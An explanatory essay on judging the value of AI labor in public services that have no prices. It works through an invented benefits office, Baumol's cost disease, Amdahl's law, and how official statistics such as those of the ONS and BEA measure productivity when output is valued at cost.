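# Judging Whether AI Labor Adds Value in Public Services That Have No Prices

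## Why public services have no prices, and what a price would have told us

Public services are the schooling, health care, policing, benefit payments and general administration that a government provides free or for far less than they cost. They make up a large part of any rich economy. In the United Kingdom they account for about a fifth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). In Australia the public sector's share was 17.6% in 2023-24, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Measuring public service productivity* (2025).

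Governments have begun to give some of this work to AI systems. By September 2026, about 3.5 million US federal employees had access to AI tools under agreements negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA). Some of what these tools do is AI labor, meaning work that a paid employee would otherwise do, whether the system helps the employee or acts alone. Judging whether AI labor is worth its cost is harder for a government than for a private firm, mostly because a government has so few prices to go by.

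### What a price does for a firm

Suppose an accountancy firm prepares 1,000 household tax returns a year at $150 each and audits 50 small companies at $6,000 each. Tax returns and audits can't be added together directly, but the $150,000 and $300,000 that customers pay for them can. The total counts one audit as equal to 40 returns because customers pay 40 times as much for it. *Public Sector Productivity* (Watson, Hoskins and Ortega-Argilés, 2025) describes private-sector output this way, as price times volume, added up over every good and service.

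Prices also carry some information about quality. If the tax office keeps finding mistakes in the returns an accounting firm prepares, the firm will have to charge less than a careful rival or lose customers. The information is imperfect, since people sometimes overpay bad accountants, but no one has to ask for it.

A price is also evidence of worth. A customer who spends $150 of her own money on a return presumably thinks it is worth at least that much to her. If the firm spent $110 preparing it, we can infer without a study that the work was worth more than the resources that went into it. *What's in A Price?* (Schreyer, 2026) states this more precisely. For a household that spends its money sensibly, the price of a good equals the money value of the satisfaction it gets from one more unit. In a competitive market, the price also equals the cost of producing one more unit, so that unit's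 value to the buyer equals its cost to the maker. Both statements concern only the last unit, so the price of a kilogram of apples reveals little about what apples in general are worth to people who love them. The match with cost also fails where a single seller dominates.

Economists call this information the price signal, and a firm that tries out AI can rely on it. Suppose the accountants give half their tax returns to an AI system. If the returns are as good as before, customers stay, costs fall and profit rises. If they are worse, customers leave or demand lower prices, and the firm's accounts show the loss alongside the saving. Ludwig von Mises, an economist and fierce defender of markets, made the classic statement of this point in 1944, in a text now available from Mises Daily as *Why Bureaucrats Aren't Like Private Sector Workers*. An efficiency expert in a business, he wrote, has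 to cut costs "without impairing the market value of the result". The expert can check that value without meeting any customers, because it already reflects the judgments of a great many of them.

Some private products, such as social media and map apps, also have no price. Schreyer points out that people hand over data or watch advertisements instead of paying, so the value of these apps to their users goes largely unrecorded. But the firms that make the apps still have advertisers who pay them, while a benefits office has no comparable customers.

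### Schools, benefits and policy advice

A state school charges no fee, and the law fixes how much schooling a child gets, so attendance reveals almost nothing about what parents would pay for schooling. One can measure a school's output by counting pupils, but as Watson and colleagues observe, a school with more pupils then has a higher output however well or badly it teaches them. Exam results are a better measure, but they also reflect a pupil's home, health and motivation, and it is hard to work out how much of a good grade to credit to the school.

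The missing price of a free public service is called its *virtual price*. Schreyer starts from E, the least a household must spend at market prices to reach a given level of wellbeing when it already receives an amount z of the service free. The virtual price is −∂E/∂z, the amount by which E falls when the household gets one more unit. If an extra hour of home care would leave a family just as well off on $30 less, the virtual price of that hour is $30. This is the proper counterpart of a market price, but no transaction reveals it. The fee doesn't reveal it either, because a public fee is a policy choice. A patient who pays nothing for treatment might pay a good deal for more of it.

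Even a claimant's willingness to pay for a benefit decision would be a poor guide to its value. She cannot take her claim to a competing office, and she wants approval, while the taxpayer wants the correct decision. Mises gave the example of export licenses. A government requires them because it wants to restrain exports, so refusals matter more to it than approvals, and "hours per license" measures nothing it cares about. He also noted that a factory that spoils a part loses a known sum, whereas an office that loses an application may seriously harm a citizen without the harm ever appearing in its accounts.

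Without prices, totals of a service's output can also mislead. Britain merged six benefits into one, Universal Credit, to remove duplicated work, so a single case file replaced several. The UK Statistics Authority calculated that counting case files as output would have shown productivity falling by up to 86%, assuming every file cost the same and inputs were unchanged. The Office for National Statistics dropped its measure of benefits administration in 2018 for fear of misleading people. If claimants bought decisions, one decision covering all six benefits would presumably have sold for about as much as six separate ones.

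The value of policy advice is even harder to measure. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, officials give much of their advice aloud in meetings, several teams contribute to most of it, and the number of written briefs depends on demand and doesn't measure their quality. In 2022, Australia's Department of Home Affairs set out to measure the performance of its groups of staff. It struggled to collect the data and combine results across teams, and instead built a dashboard of staff engagement, leave and turnover, which describe the staff rather than their performance. An AI system that doubled the number of briefs would make the problem worse, because the count would rise even if ministers, with twice as much to read, were no better advised.

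Mises concluded that no yardstick for such work exists and that time studies of it are useless. That seems too strong, because he also allowed that experienced senior clerks can judge the work of their juniors. Reviews of three central Australian departments between 1993 and 1995 likewise found that it was possible to assess the quality of policy advice with some judgment, though tracing its results was difficult. So it is possible to judge quality without prices, but this takes reviewers and money to pay them.

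When a public service has no price, statisticians usually value it at what it costs to provide. The UK Statistics Authority argues that no provider would knowingly spend more on a service than the provider thinks it is worth, so cost sets a minimum for the service's value, at least as the provider sees it. The authority acknowledges that statisticians use cost because the figures are available. Cost can understate value, since a program that helps people stop smoking is cheap and prevents expensive cancer operations. AI labor adds another problem, because it is attractive for making decisions cheaper, yet valuing decisions at cost implies that cheaper decisions are less valuable.

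### The price of the AI

The one real market price here is what the government pays for the AI, and it is peculiar. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency. From October 2026 a new agreement replaced that offer with metered pricing at half the normal rate per token (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In late November GSA's official price list, *Buy SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the agency's term for AI), offered Anthropic's Claude at 40% off the token rate and Google's Gemini at $0.47 for a whole agency.

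Suppose an agency used ChatGPT heavily to process claims. Its bill may have risen from a dollar to many thousands of dollars at the start of October, but the value of its decisions to claimants did not change. The price of the AI is the price of an input, so it should be counted as a cost. A purchase at $0.47 shows only that some official thought the tool was worth at least 47 cents.

The promotional price is misleading even as a measure of cost. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that such a price makes a deal look cheap and safe, while the real costs, such as dependence on the product and a weaker negotiating position, come later. GSA attributes about $1.4 billion of savings to its AI agreements, but that estimate covers purchasing and doesn't show whether AI helped claimants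 waiting for a decision.

### From AI use to value

The benefits office in this example is invented, as are its numbers. It employs 100 caseworkers at $60,000 a year each, and they decide 50,000 claims a year. The office then brings in an AI system that decides 20,000 of the claims at $12 each, and it keeps 60 caseworkers for the rest.

| Invented benefits office | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 100 | 60 |
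| Claims that caseworkers decide | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Claims that the AI decides | 0 | 20,000 |
| Wages | $6,000,000 | $3,600,000 |
| AI bill | $0 | $240,000 |
| Total cost | $6,000,000 | $3,840,000 |
| Cost per claim | $120 | $76.80 |

The caseworkers and the AI system are *inputs*, the things a service uses. The 50,000 decisions are its *output*, what it delivers. An *outcome* is what changes for people as a result, such as a family keeping up with its rent because the money came. *Productivity* is output divided by input. Labor productivity counts only the workers as input, and here it rises 67%, from 500 claims per caseworker to 833. Total factor productivity counts all the inputs. Claims per dollar, a rough stand-in for it, rise less, by 56%, because the dollars include the AI bill.

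Officials reason in much the same way. *The Government Efficiency Framework*, from the UK government, illustrates "technical efficiency" with a call centre that automates part of its work and handles its 5,000 queries a day with half the staff.

For AI to leave the public better off, it has to save time, and that time has to become output, either more claims processed or the same number processed by fewer people. The quality of the output has to hold up, decisions of that quality have to produce the outcomes the service exists for, and those outcomes have to be worth more than everything spent on them. The accountancy firm can skip the middle steps because its customers' payments show whether the returns were good enough, but the benefits office has to establish each step separately.

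To put a figure on AI's productivity benefits, officials following the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) estimate the time it saves and multiply by average salaries. But a salary is the price of an input, an hour of a caseworker's time. The public gains that much only if the caseworker uses the saved hour for something worth at least as much. Valuing the outcomes themselves takes longer. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's guide to evaluation, treats value for money as a balanced judgment in which some benefits will never have a money figure.

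The table also has a weakness unrelated to value. It compares the office with its own past, but it should compare it with the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the AI. Suppose the 20,000 claims that went to the AI were the simple ones, which used to take a caseworker half the average time. They were 40% of the claims but only 20% of the work, so the remaining 30,000 need 80 caseworkers. The office would spend $5.04 million, and claims per dollar would rise by 19%. If the office had cut its staff to 60 based on the first calculation, its queue would grow, or tired caseworkers would decide hard cases too fast. For this reason the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, advises departments to document how the work runs before the AI arrives and to describe carefully what they are comparing the AI with. By then, evaluators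 had carried out few studies of AI's impact in government.

Better staffing figures would still leave the larger gap, because every row of the table counts people, claims or dollars, and a wrong refusal counts as one claim just as a right one does. The British framework excludes the cost of appeals from the cost per transaction, so the AI's decisions would still come to $12 each even if claimants were overturning thousands of them. The framework's list of benefits includes a caution that automated tools may in some cases increase incorrect decisions. Dissatisfied customers of the accountancy firm would take their $150 elsewhere, but someone wrongly refused benefits may appeal or may simply give up, and if she gives up, the office's figures look no worse. The 56% gain is real if the AI's 20,000 decisions are as good as the ones the caseworkers would have made, but these figures can't show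 whether they are.

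## Baumol's cost disease and whether AI could ease it

The invented benefits office spent $120 on each claim before its AI system arrived. That figure would have risen even if the office had changed nothing. Caseworkers expect their pay to keep up with pay elsewhere, but a caseworker who decides 500 claims this year will probably decide about 500 next year. The American economist William Baumol explained that services whose productivity grows slowly become steadily more expensive, because their wages follow wages in the rest of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and part of the hope for AI in government is that it will cure this disease.

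### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided an economy into two sectors. In the stagnant sector (he called it "nonprogressive"), output per hour of work never changes. In the progressive sector it grows at a constant rate r, thanks to new machines, new ideas and larger scale. If L₁ people work in the stagnant sector and L₂ in the progressive one, their outputs at time t are

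Y₁ = aL₁
Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

where a and b are constants. Workers can change jobs, so in the long run neither sector can pay much less than the other. Baumol simplified this to a single wage that rises with productivity in the progressive sector:

W = W₀eʳᵗ

He also ignored every cost except labor, which makes the cost of one unit simply the wage bill divided by output:

C₁ = WL₁/Y₁ = (W₀/a)eʳᵗ
C₂ = WL₂/Y₂ = W₀/b

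So unit cost rises without limit at the rate r in the stagnant sector and stays constant in the progressive sector.

Suppose r is 2% a year. A factory worker who earns $60,000 and makes 200 air conditioners a year adds $300 in wages to the cost of each. Thirty-five years later, her successor earns $120,000 and makes 400, so the wage cost is still $300. A caseworker's pay also doubles over that time, but she still decides 500 claims a year, so the wage cost of each claim rises from $120 to $240. Dividing C₁ by C₂ gives (b/a)eʳᵗ, which doesn't include the wage. If pay in both jobs rises faster or slower than factory productivity, the dollar figures change, but a claim still doubles in cost relative to an air conditioner.

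Baumol argued that output per hour stands still in one sector because labor there is practically the product itself, while in other work it is only a means to the product. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into it, but parents care how many children share a teacher and treat class size as a sign of quality. His extreme case was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players two and a half person-hours to perform, however well it is managed.

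What happens next depends on whether people still want the stagnant sector's output as it gets dearer. Where they can do without it, it shrinks into a luxury trade, as fine pottery had done by 1967. Governments, though, keep paying for schools and hospitals. Suppose that 20 of every 100 workers are in public services, and that the government wants these services to grow in step with everything else. Baumol's formula for the number of workers they need is

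L₁ = LKeʳᵗ/(1 + Keʳᵗ)

where L is the whole workforce and K is the starting ratio of stagnant to progressive workers, here 20/80 or 0.25. After 35 years at 2%, public services need 33 workers of every 100. Total output grows at r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), which falls from 1.6% a year at the start to 1.3%, and it heads toward zero as the stagnant sector absorbs almost everyone.

The country is still richer after those 35 years, with 67% more public services and 67% more of everything else, so it can afford the more expensive services. But public services now take 33% of national income instead of 20%, and taxes have to rise to match. Baumol doubted that any one city could raise taxes that much, since wealthy people and firms can move to another. Where people buy such services for themselves, poorer households may be unable to afford them. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a review of the theory in the journal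 *Intereconomics*, discusses this problem.

### Rising cost is no proof of waste

The benefits office whose cost per claim rose from $120 to $240 worked just as well at the end as at the beginning. Baumol was writing about American cities, where reforming mayors had taken office determined to fix the budget and found deficits that nobody could explain. He thought much of the trouble came from the cities' rising spending on teachers, police and hospitals, though it was easy to blame inefficiency and corruption. He wrote that "no man and no group should be blamed" for this trend.

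The cost disease can become an excuse. The model explains cost increases only up to the rate of wage growth. If the office's cost per claim had risen by $180 to $300, the cost disease would explain $120 of the increase, and the managers would still have to explain the other $60. Economists have also disagreed about how much of the rise in American universities' costs the disease explains. Robert Archibald and David Feldman concluded in 2006 that it was the main reason, while Robert Martin and Carter Hill put its share at between 23% and 32% in 2014.

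Cost disease also changes the baseline for judging AI. Suppose an AI system holds the cost of a claim at $120 for ten years. A before-and-after comparison would show no saving. But with wages rising 2% a year, the same claim would have cost $146 by the end without the AI, so the system saves $26 per claim. This effect matters little in a three-month trial but a good deal in a ten-year business case.

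### What the industry data show

Baumol published no data with his model. The American economist William Nordhaus ran the standard test in 2008, using data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. When one industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than another's, its prices rose almost exactly one point a year more slowly. Nordhaus also estimated that the shift toward stagnant industries had cut overall productivity growth by slightly more than half a point a year. Baumol had assumed that output in the two sectors would grow at the same rate, but Nordhaus found that it grew faster where productivity did.

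In *Productivity growth in Europe*, Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor repeated Nordhaus's tests on 16 sectors in 16 European countries between 1995 and 2020. They related each sector's yearly growth in prices, output, hours and wages to its productivity growth, controlling for country, sector and year. Prices rose 0.18 percentage points more slowly for each extra point of labor productivity growth, but only about 0.05 points more slowly for each extra point of total factor productivity growth. Nordhaus also found that prices rose more slowly where productivity grew faster, but his effect was far larger. Noise in the yearly productivity data pulls estimates like these toward zero, so the two results are probably closer than they look.

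Wages behaved roughly as Baumol assumed. A sector's wage growth had no detectable relation to the growth of its own labor productivity, so workers in slow sectors were not falling behind. (With total factor productivity there was a slight negative link, and the researchers call the wage evidence inconclusive.)

Hennessy and colleagues found almost no drag on growth from Baumol's cost disease. They recalculated overall productivity growth as if every sector had kept its 1995 share of the economy, and the result was nearly the same as actual growth, probably because the shares hardly changed over those 25 years. They think an aging population, which needs more health and social care, could change that.

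Some economists doubt that Baumol's cost disease has to slow overall growth. Nicholas Oulton argued in 2001 that many services with slow productivity growth are inputs to other industries, and that overall growth can rise as they expand. Jochen Hartwig and Hagen Krämer replied in 2019 that this argument was logically consistent but didn't fit the data, which showed growth slowing.

The evidence is good for rising relative prices but mixed for slower national growth. For public services, even the price result is somewhat suspect. Because these services have no market price, statisticians often have to calculate one from costs and a count of output. If they count too much output, the same mistake makes productivity look too high and the price look too low. Some of the link between productivity and price would therefore appear even if Baumol were wrong.

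### British public services since 1997

The United Kingdom's official figures for public service productivity go back to 1997. The Office for National Statistics compares the quantity of services delivered with the quantity of everything used to deliver them, including staff, purchases, and wear on buildings and equipment. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, productivity on this measure grew by an average of 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, or less than 5% in total. It grew by 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2019, so it must have fallen slightly between 1997 and 2009.

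The IFS also measures funding productivity, the amount of service delivered per pound of funding, which fell between 1997 and 2019. Staff and equipment delivered slightly more, but the services became more expensive to provide, presumably because pay and other input prices rose faster than productivity, which is how the cost disease affects public budgets.

It is harder to say whether public services fell behind the rest of the economy. Until the autumn of 2026, the official figure for growth in output per hour across the whole economy between 2009 and 2019 was 0.7% a year, the same as for public services. Then the ONS changed its method, because its main survey had been overstating the hours people worked. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) gives the new figure as 1.3%. Public services now appeared to have grown at about half the pace of the economy, but only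 because the measurement had changed. The ONS warns against comparing these figures at all, since output per hour leaves out equipment and purchases.

The gap that has opened since the pandemic between productivity in public services and in the whole economy is too wide for a change of method to close easily. In 2025 public service productivity was 2.5% below its 2019 level (ONS, *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK*, August 2026), while output per hour in the whole economy ended the year 6.3% above its 2019 level (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, *Q3 2026*, 2026). But this gap is mostly due to a shock, not to the slow drift Baumol described. Healthcare productivity fell by 23.7% in 2020 alone. Productivity growth across public services has since returned to about its old pace, at 0.7% in 2024 and 0.9% in 2025. The ONS's uncertainty range for growth in 2025 is -1.3% to 3.2%, so nobody could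 identify an effect of AI from these totals.

### Is the stagnation real?

One long-standing objection to Baumol is that services look stagnant because statisticians can't measure their improvement. British figures lend this some support. In 2023 the ONS measured only 61.9% of public service output directly. It assumed that the rest grew exactly as fast as inputs, which sets productivity growth there at zero. The 1.4% productivity growth that year therefore came entirely from the directly measured services, whose productivity must have risen by about 2.3%. Education productivity rose 0.5% before the ONS adjusted for quality and 1.9% after. When the ONS improved its methods as part of the National Statistician's review of public service measurement, it raised its estimates of growth between 1997 and 2019.

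Better measurement can also lower estimates of output growth. By a simple count, the output of courts, prisons, probation and fire services rose 2.9% in 2023. After the ONS adjusted for slower courts and more reoffending, the estimate became a 4.7% fall.

Baumol's defenders also have a reply that doesn't depend on the figures. Even if every lesson were twice as good as the statistics suggest, the school would still have to pay a teacher the going wage to teach 30 children, and its bill would still rise as fast as wages do. Better statistics might show that the money was well spent, but the government would still have to find the money.

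I think a bigger problem for Baumol is that activities move between his sectors. He held that an activity's technology, not an accident of its history, determined its sector. In 1967 he classed retailing as stagnant and treated self-service and the supermarket as improvements that wouldn't keep coming. Hennessy and colleagues class retailing with manufacturing, in a group whose productivity has grown faster than that of education and health. British healthcare was hardly stagnant before the pandemic either, with productivity growing 1.3% a year in the decade to 2019, according to the ONS. Baumol did allow that his sectors differed only in degree. If an activity can leave the stagnant group, it is reasonable to ask whether AI could help others do so.

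### AI as a cure

In its review of the British government's 2025 spending plans, the IFS said that AI might raise public service productivity but that the size of the gain was very uncertain. It also noted that earlier governments had repeatedly promised savings from digital services.

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast as people did, or, counting money instead of time, at 1/k of the cost. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so productivity rises by the factor

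1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967, the year of Baumol's paper. In the invented benefits office, AI took over 40% of the claims at a tenth of the cost, so s = 0.4 and k = 10. The factor is then 1.56, which is the 56% gain in claims per dollar from the earlier table. If the AI were free and instant, the factor would be 1/0.6, or 1.67.

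| Share of work done by AI | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI free and instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Once the AI is ten times as fast as a person, making it faster adds little unless it already does most of the work. Increasing its share of the work matters more, and that share should be measured by the work involved rather than the number of cases. In the version where the AI took the simple claims, the benefits office gained only 19% because those claims made up a smaller share of the work than of the cases.

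Even so, a factor of 1.67 is very large for public services. At 0.7% a year, British services would need about 73 years to gain as much. The IFS calculates that the government's plans imply a total rise of 2.9% by 2028–29. AI that cost nothing could deliver that by taking over work that uses less than 3% of the services' resources, provided that staff put the freed time to use.

But the AI cuts the cost per claim only once. With the AI, a claim costs $76.80, of which $72 is caseworkers' pay and $4.80 is the AI. Pay keeps rising 2% a year, so the cost per claim rises 1.9% the next year, almost as fast as before. After about 24 years it is back at $120. The office is still far better off, since a claim would by then cost $192 without AI. Cheaper AI would barely slow the increase, because the AI accounts for only $4.80 of the cost.

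To keep the cost of a claim flat, the office would have to keep reducing the human work in it by about 2% every year. The caseworkers' part would have to fall from 60% of the original work to 30% after 35 years and 15% after 70. Baumol said that stagnant services improve only sporadically, while improvements in the progressive sector are cumulative. AI would cure the cost disease if its share of the work kept growing, and would otherwise give large, one-time relief.

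There is a fair case that the share will keep growing. A supermarket reorganizes a shop once, but AI systems have improved year after year, and an office that has learned to use one can often hand more work to its successor. Claims processing also looks like a good candidate for productivity growth by Baumol's test, because a claimant wants a correct decision soon and, like the buyer of an air conditioner, doesn't care how many hours of work went into it. Productivity in benefits offices may have grown slowly, as it has in schools, only because no machine could read a claim.

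The case against AI easing the cost disease is strongest where the labor is itself the product. If parents want an adult in the room with their seven-year-old, the school will still need one even if it has an excellent AI tutor. Baumol likewise thought in 1967 that computers were no substitute for a physician's personal attention. Law can have a similar effect. If a government requires a caseworker to review every refusal, and these reviews make up a tenth of the original work, no AI can raise the office's productivity more than tenfold. Once the office reaches that limit, the cost of a claim rises with wages again.

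AI could also make the disease worse. If it raised productivity growth in the rest of the economy from 2% to 4% a year, and wages kept pace, the cost of an unchanged service would double in 18 years instead of 35. If AI replaced so many workers that wages stopped rising with productivity, the government's pay bill would grow more slowly. The service would still become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, but only because the goods were getting cheaper.

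Over a few decades, the difference between a single productivity gain and continuing gains becomes very large. The IFS cites projections by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, in which health spending in 2073–74 is 10.7% of GDP if health productivity grows quickly and 20.1% if it grows slowly. A single 25% jump in productivity would lower the higher figure to roughly 16%. Closing the rest of the gap would require sustained faster productivity growth.

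## How official statistics count AI work when output is valued at cost

Official figures can't show productivity gains from AI in much of government. In other parts, an AI system that does the same work for less money can make output appear to fall. Both problems come from the methods statisticians use to value output that has no price.

### Diewert's three methods

Erwin Diewert's *Productivity Measurement in the Public Sector* (2017) describes three ways to value output that nobody buys. The best is to find out what users would pay for the service. If researchers knew that a benefit decision was worth $300 and a new passport $90, statisticians could use those figures as prices. AI would then cause no special trouble, since a correct benefit decision would count as $300 whether a caseworker or a machine made it.

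Researchers rarely know what a public service without a price is worth, so they usually value it at cost. If a decision costs $120 to make and a passport costs $40, statisticians count one decision as equal to three passports. Costs used this way in place of prices are called cost weights.

Cost weights can't be used where nobody can count the output, as in defense. Statisticians then assume that output grew exactly as fast as inputs. If a navy uses 3% more sailors, fuel and ships than last year, its output is recorded as rising 3%. Under this inputs-equals-outputs convention, measured productivity can't change. Diewert reserves the convention for services with little or no information on output. But British statisticians applied it to all of government from the early 1960s until 1998, according to the economist Tony Atkinson's 2005 review of British government statistics.

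### What Britain, the United States and Australia count

Britain now uses both direct measurement and the convention. For most of health care and education, the ONS counts activities, such as medical tests and pupils in school, and weights them by unit cost. It applies the convention to all of defense, immigration, and a group of other services ranging from waste management to basic research, which together made up 26.7% of public service spending in 2023. The convention also covers parts of other services, including nearly half of police work and the 12% of health care delivered by providers outside the National Health Service. The ONS says the convention covers about a third of output in total, although its figure for directly measured output in 2023 implies 38%.

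The convention that output grows at the same rate as inputs can produce odd results. Inputs to the immigration service rose 20.6% in 2023, mainly because of high demand for asylum services, and more asylum seekers needed extra accommodation, often at much higher cost. ONS statisticians therefore recorded a 20.6% rise in output too. If an AI system had helped officials clear the asylum backlog and empty the extra accommodation, the statisticians would have recorded a fall in output.

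A rise in the price of AI can count as a rise in output. For the group of other services, the ONS takes total spending, removes general consumer price inflation, and uses the result for both input and output. Suppose a department that spends £10 million a year pays £1 for an AI tool, and the supplier then raises the price to £500,000. If nothing else changes, the department's measured output will rise by 5%.

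The United States relies on the convention far more than Britain does. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, values government output as the sum of staff pay, purchases, and wear on buildings and equipment. BEA's *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2019) explains that its estimates of real growth in government services generally follow real inputs and so assume no change in productivity. The exceptions are agencies that sell most of what they produce, such as the Postal Service. BEA groups these agencies with private businesses. Where it can, BEA would prefer to count services, such as fires extinguished or patients treated. But its research on this was still preliminary in 2019, and it noted that British counts of cases had drawn criticism.

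Australia's headline productivity measure avoids the problem by excluding health, education and public administration, because they have so few market prices. The Productivity Commission's *Non-market sector productivity* calls the existing direct counts of their output a "workaround".

These choices change the measured size of the economy. *New Measures of Public Service Productivity* (Heys, 2025) estimates that with Britain's newest methods, annual growth since 1997 would have been about 0.5 percentage points higher for public sector output and 0.1 points higher for GDP.

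### How a free AI tool can lower measured productivity

Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, argue that valuing output at cost is worse than uninformative, because it can make a real improvement look like a decline. They start from the textbook definition of total factor productivity,

A = Y/f(K, L)

where Y is the service's true output and f(K, L) is what it could produce from capital K and labor L with the technology available. A statistician who can't observe Y replaces it with the cost of the inputs, where r and w are the inflation-adjusted prices of capital and labor:

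Ŷ = rK + wL

Measured productivity is then

 = (rK + wL)/f(K, L)

Suppose a public clinic adopts a free AI chatbot that sorts patients' inquiries, one of Kuosmanen and Zhou's examples. The staff now handle more cases a day with the same hours, pay and equipment. The top of the fraction stays the same, but the bottom rises because the same people and equipment can now produce more, so the fraction falls.

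Suppose the invented benefits office, before it has any system that decides claims, gets a free tool that lets each caseworker decide 600 claims a year instead of 500. The office still spends $6 million, but it can now produce 60,000 decisions instead of 50,000. Its true output per dollar rises 20%, while its measured productivity falls 17%, from 120 to 100. This measure of "productivity" is the cost of a claim in dollars, so it falls whenever the service gets cheaper.

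Kuosmanen and Zhou derive three more paradoxes from the same logic. Measured productivity falls if a hospital moves clerical work from paid staff to a self-service kiosk it already owns, if a service grows to a more efficient size, or if a service pays less for its supplies. A government that negotiated a discount on AI would therefore look less productive. Kuosmanen and Zhou suggest reading such figures with "reverse psychology".

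Using regulated prices doesn't solve the problem either. If a city runs the same buses with the same passengers but halves the fare, its revenue falls, and so does any measure of productivity that uses revenue as output.

The algebra is right, but I doubt it describes what statistical offices do. The calculation requires knowing how much the staff could produce with the new tool, and a statistician who knew that would have little need to value output at cost. In practice, the ONS compares output growth with input growth. Under the inputs-equals-outputs convention, the free tool changes neither, so productivity stays flat. Diewert also holds that the convention makes productivity constant.

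Kuosmanen and Zhou plot productivity in education and in health and social work in Britain and Finland from 1995 to 2020, using a European database that values output at cost, and find large declines. They don't test whether better technology caused those declines. The ONS, which counts most health care directly, found that productivity in British health care rose in the decade to 2019, so the declines seem to come largely from the method. For AI, it is safer to conclude only that if officials value a service's output by its inputs, a free tool that lets staff decide 20% more claims won't change the service's productivity figures.

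### Why the year of the weights matters

One might expect a simple count of claims to fix this. Kuosmanen and Zhou prove that it doesn't if the weights are current unit costs. Let αᵢ be the share of total cost that goes to output i, and yᵢ the number of units of it. The unit cost is

cᵢ = αᵢ(rK + wL)/yᵢ

Total output is the sum of cᵢyᵢ over all the service's outputs. The yᵢ cancel and the shares add up to one, which leaves rK + wL, the cost of the inputs. In the benefits office, 50,000 claims at $120 and 60,000 claims at $100 both come to $6 million, so the extra 10,000 decisions don't raise measured output.

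The proof assumes that statisticians can divide the whole cost of a service, in proportion, among the outputs they count. But hospitals and schools have overheads that belong to no particular output, and they do things that nobody counts. Kuosmanen and Zhou accept this but maintain that their criticism still holds.

A more important condition is that each year's output is valued at that year's costs. Diewert's *The Measurement of Nonmarket Sector Outputs and Inputs Using Cost Weights* (2008) had already shown that gains appear when statisticians apply the same weights to both years. At last year's cost of $120, the 60,000 claims are worth $7.2 million, up from $6 million, so output rises 20%. Inputs haven't changed, so productivity also rises 20%. For each pair of years, the ONS likewise weights activities by their unit costs in the earlier year.

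So Kuosmanen and Zhou's result doesn't apply to British growth rates for services that the ONS counts directly. But Diewert's result depends on claims decided with the new tool being in the same category as claims decided without it. Claims that an AI system decides by itself could easily end up in a separate category.

### The benefits office under three rules

In the example from the first section, the AI system decides 20,000 of the 50,000 claims at $12 each, 60 caseworkers decide the rest, and the office's costs fall from $6 million to $3.84 million. I assume wages stay the same and the AI's decisions are as good as the caseworkers'. The gain in the statistics depends entirely on how statisticians value the output.

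Under the inputs-equals-outputs convention, the office's measured output falls 36% because its costs do, even though every claimant still gets a decision. GDP falls by $2.16 million unless the 40 former caseworkers produce something elsewhere. If the office had instead bought the AI and kept all 100 caseworkers, its measured output would have risen 4%, even if nobody had used the system.

Now suppose statisticians do count the claims, but treat those the AI decides as a separate, cheaper product. Diewert analyzed this case using a new medical procedure that does exactly what an old one does for less money. If the old method cost c₁ per unit and the new one would have cost c₂ in the earlier year, the index gives

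output growth factor = (units by old method now + (c₂/c₁) × units by new method now)/units before

For the benefits office, this is (30,000 + 0.1 × 20,000)/50,000, or 0.64. Output again falls 36% and productivity is flat, because each claim that moves to the AI loses nine-tenths of its weight. Diewert's correct answer is total units now divided by total units before, which here is 1.

That correct answer amounts to weighting equal claims equally, so each of the 50,000 claims counts as $120, whoever decides it. Output is unchanged, inputs fall 36%, and productivity rises 56%, the same as the gain in claims per dollar in the first section.

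| How statisticians treat the claims | Output before | Output after | Change in output | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output assumed equal to inputs | $6,000,000 | $3,840,000 | −36% | 0% |
| AI-decided claims as a separate, cheaper product | $6,000,000 | $3,840,000 | −36% | 0% |
| Equal weights for equal claims | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 | 0% | +56% |

Treating the claims handled by the AI as a separate product lowers measured output every time more work moves from caseworkers to the AI. If the AI took on another 10,000 claims the following year, with caseworkers cut in proportion, measured output would fall a further 28%.

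Equal weights can also mislead when some claims take more work than others. Suppose the AI handles only simple claims, which used to take a caseworker half the average time and so cost $60. If a quicker service attracts another 10,000 simple claims, measured output rises 20% if they are weighted at the average cost of $120, but only 10% if they are weighted at $60. An AI-decided claim should be compared with the same kind of claim decided by a person.

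### Universal Credit

British statisticians faced this problem before AI was involved, when Universal Credit replaced six older benefits. Counting files could have shown productivity falling by up to 86%, mostly because replacing six files with one cuts the count by 83%.

Weighting the files by cost would also have hidden any saving. As the UK Statistics Authority explains, if Universal Credit delivered the same support more cheaply, its files would get a lower weight, output would fall along with inputs, and productivity would stay the same. After the ONS dropped its count in 2018, it applied the inputs-equals-outputs convention to benefits administration, so measured productivity was constant by definition during the largest reorganization of British benefits in decades.

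The authority's review recommended replacing the cost weights with benefit weights, which are the average payments that claimants receive. If qᵢ is last year's number of claimants of benefit i, qᵢ′ is this year's, and bᵢ is last year's average payment, then

output growth factor = Σbᵢqᵢ′/Σbᵢqᵢ

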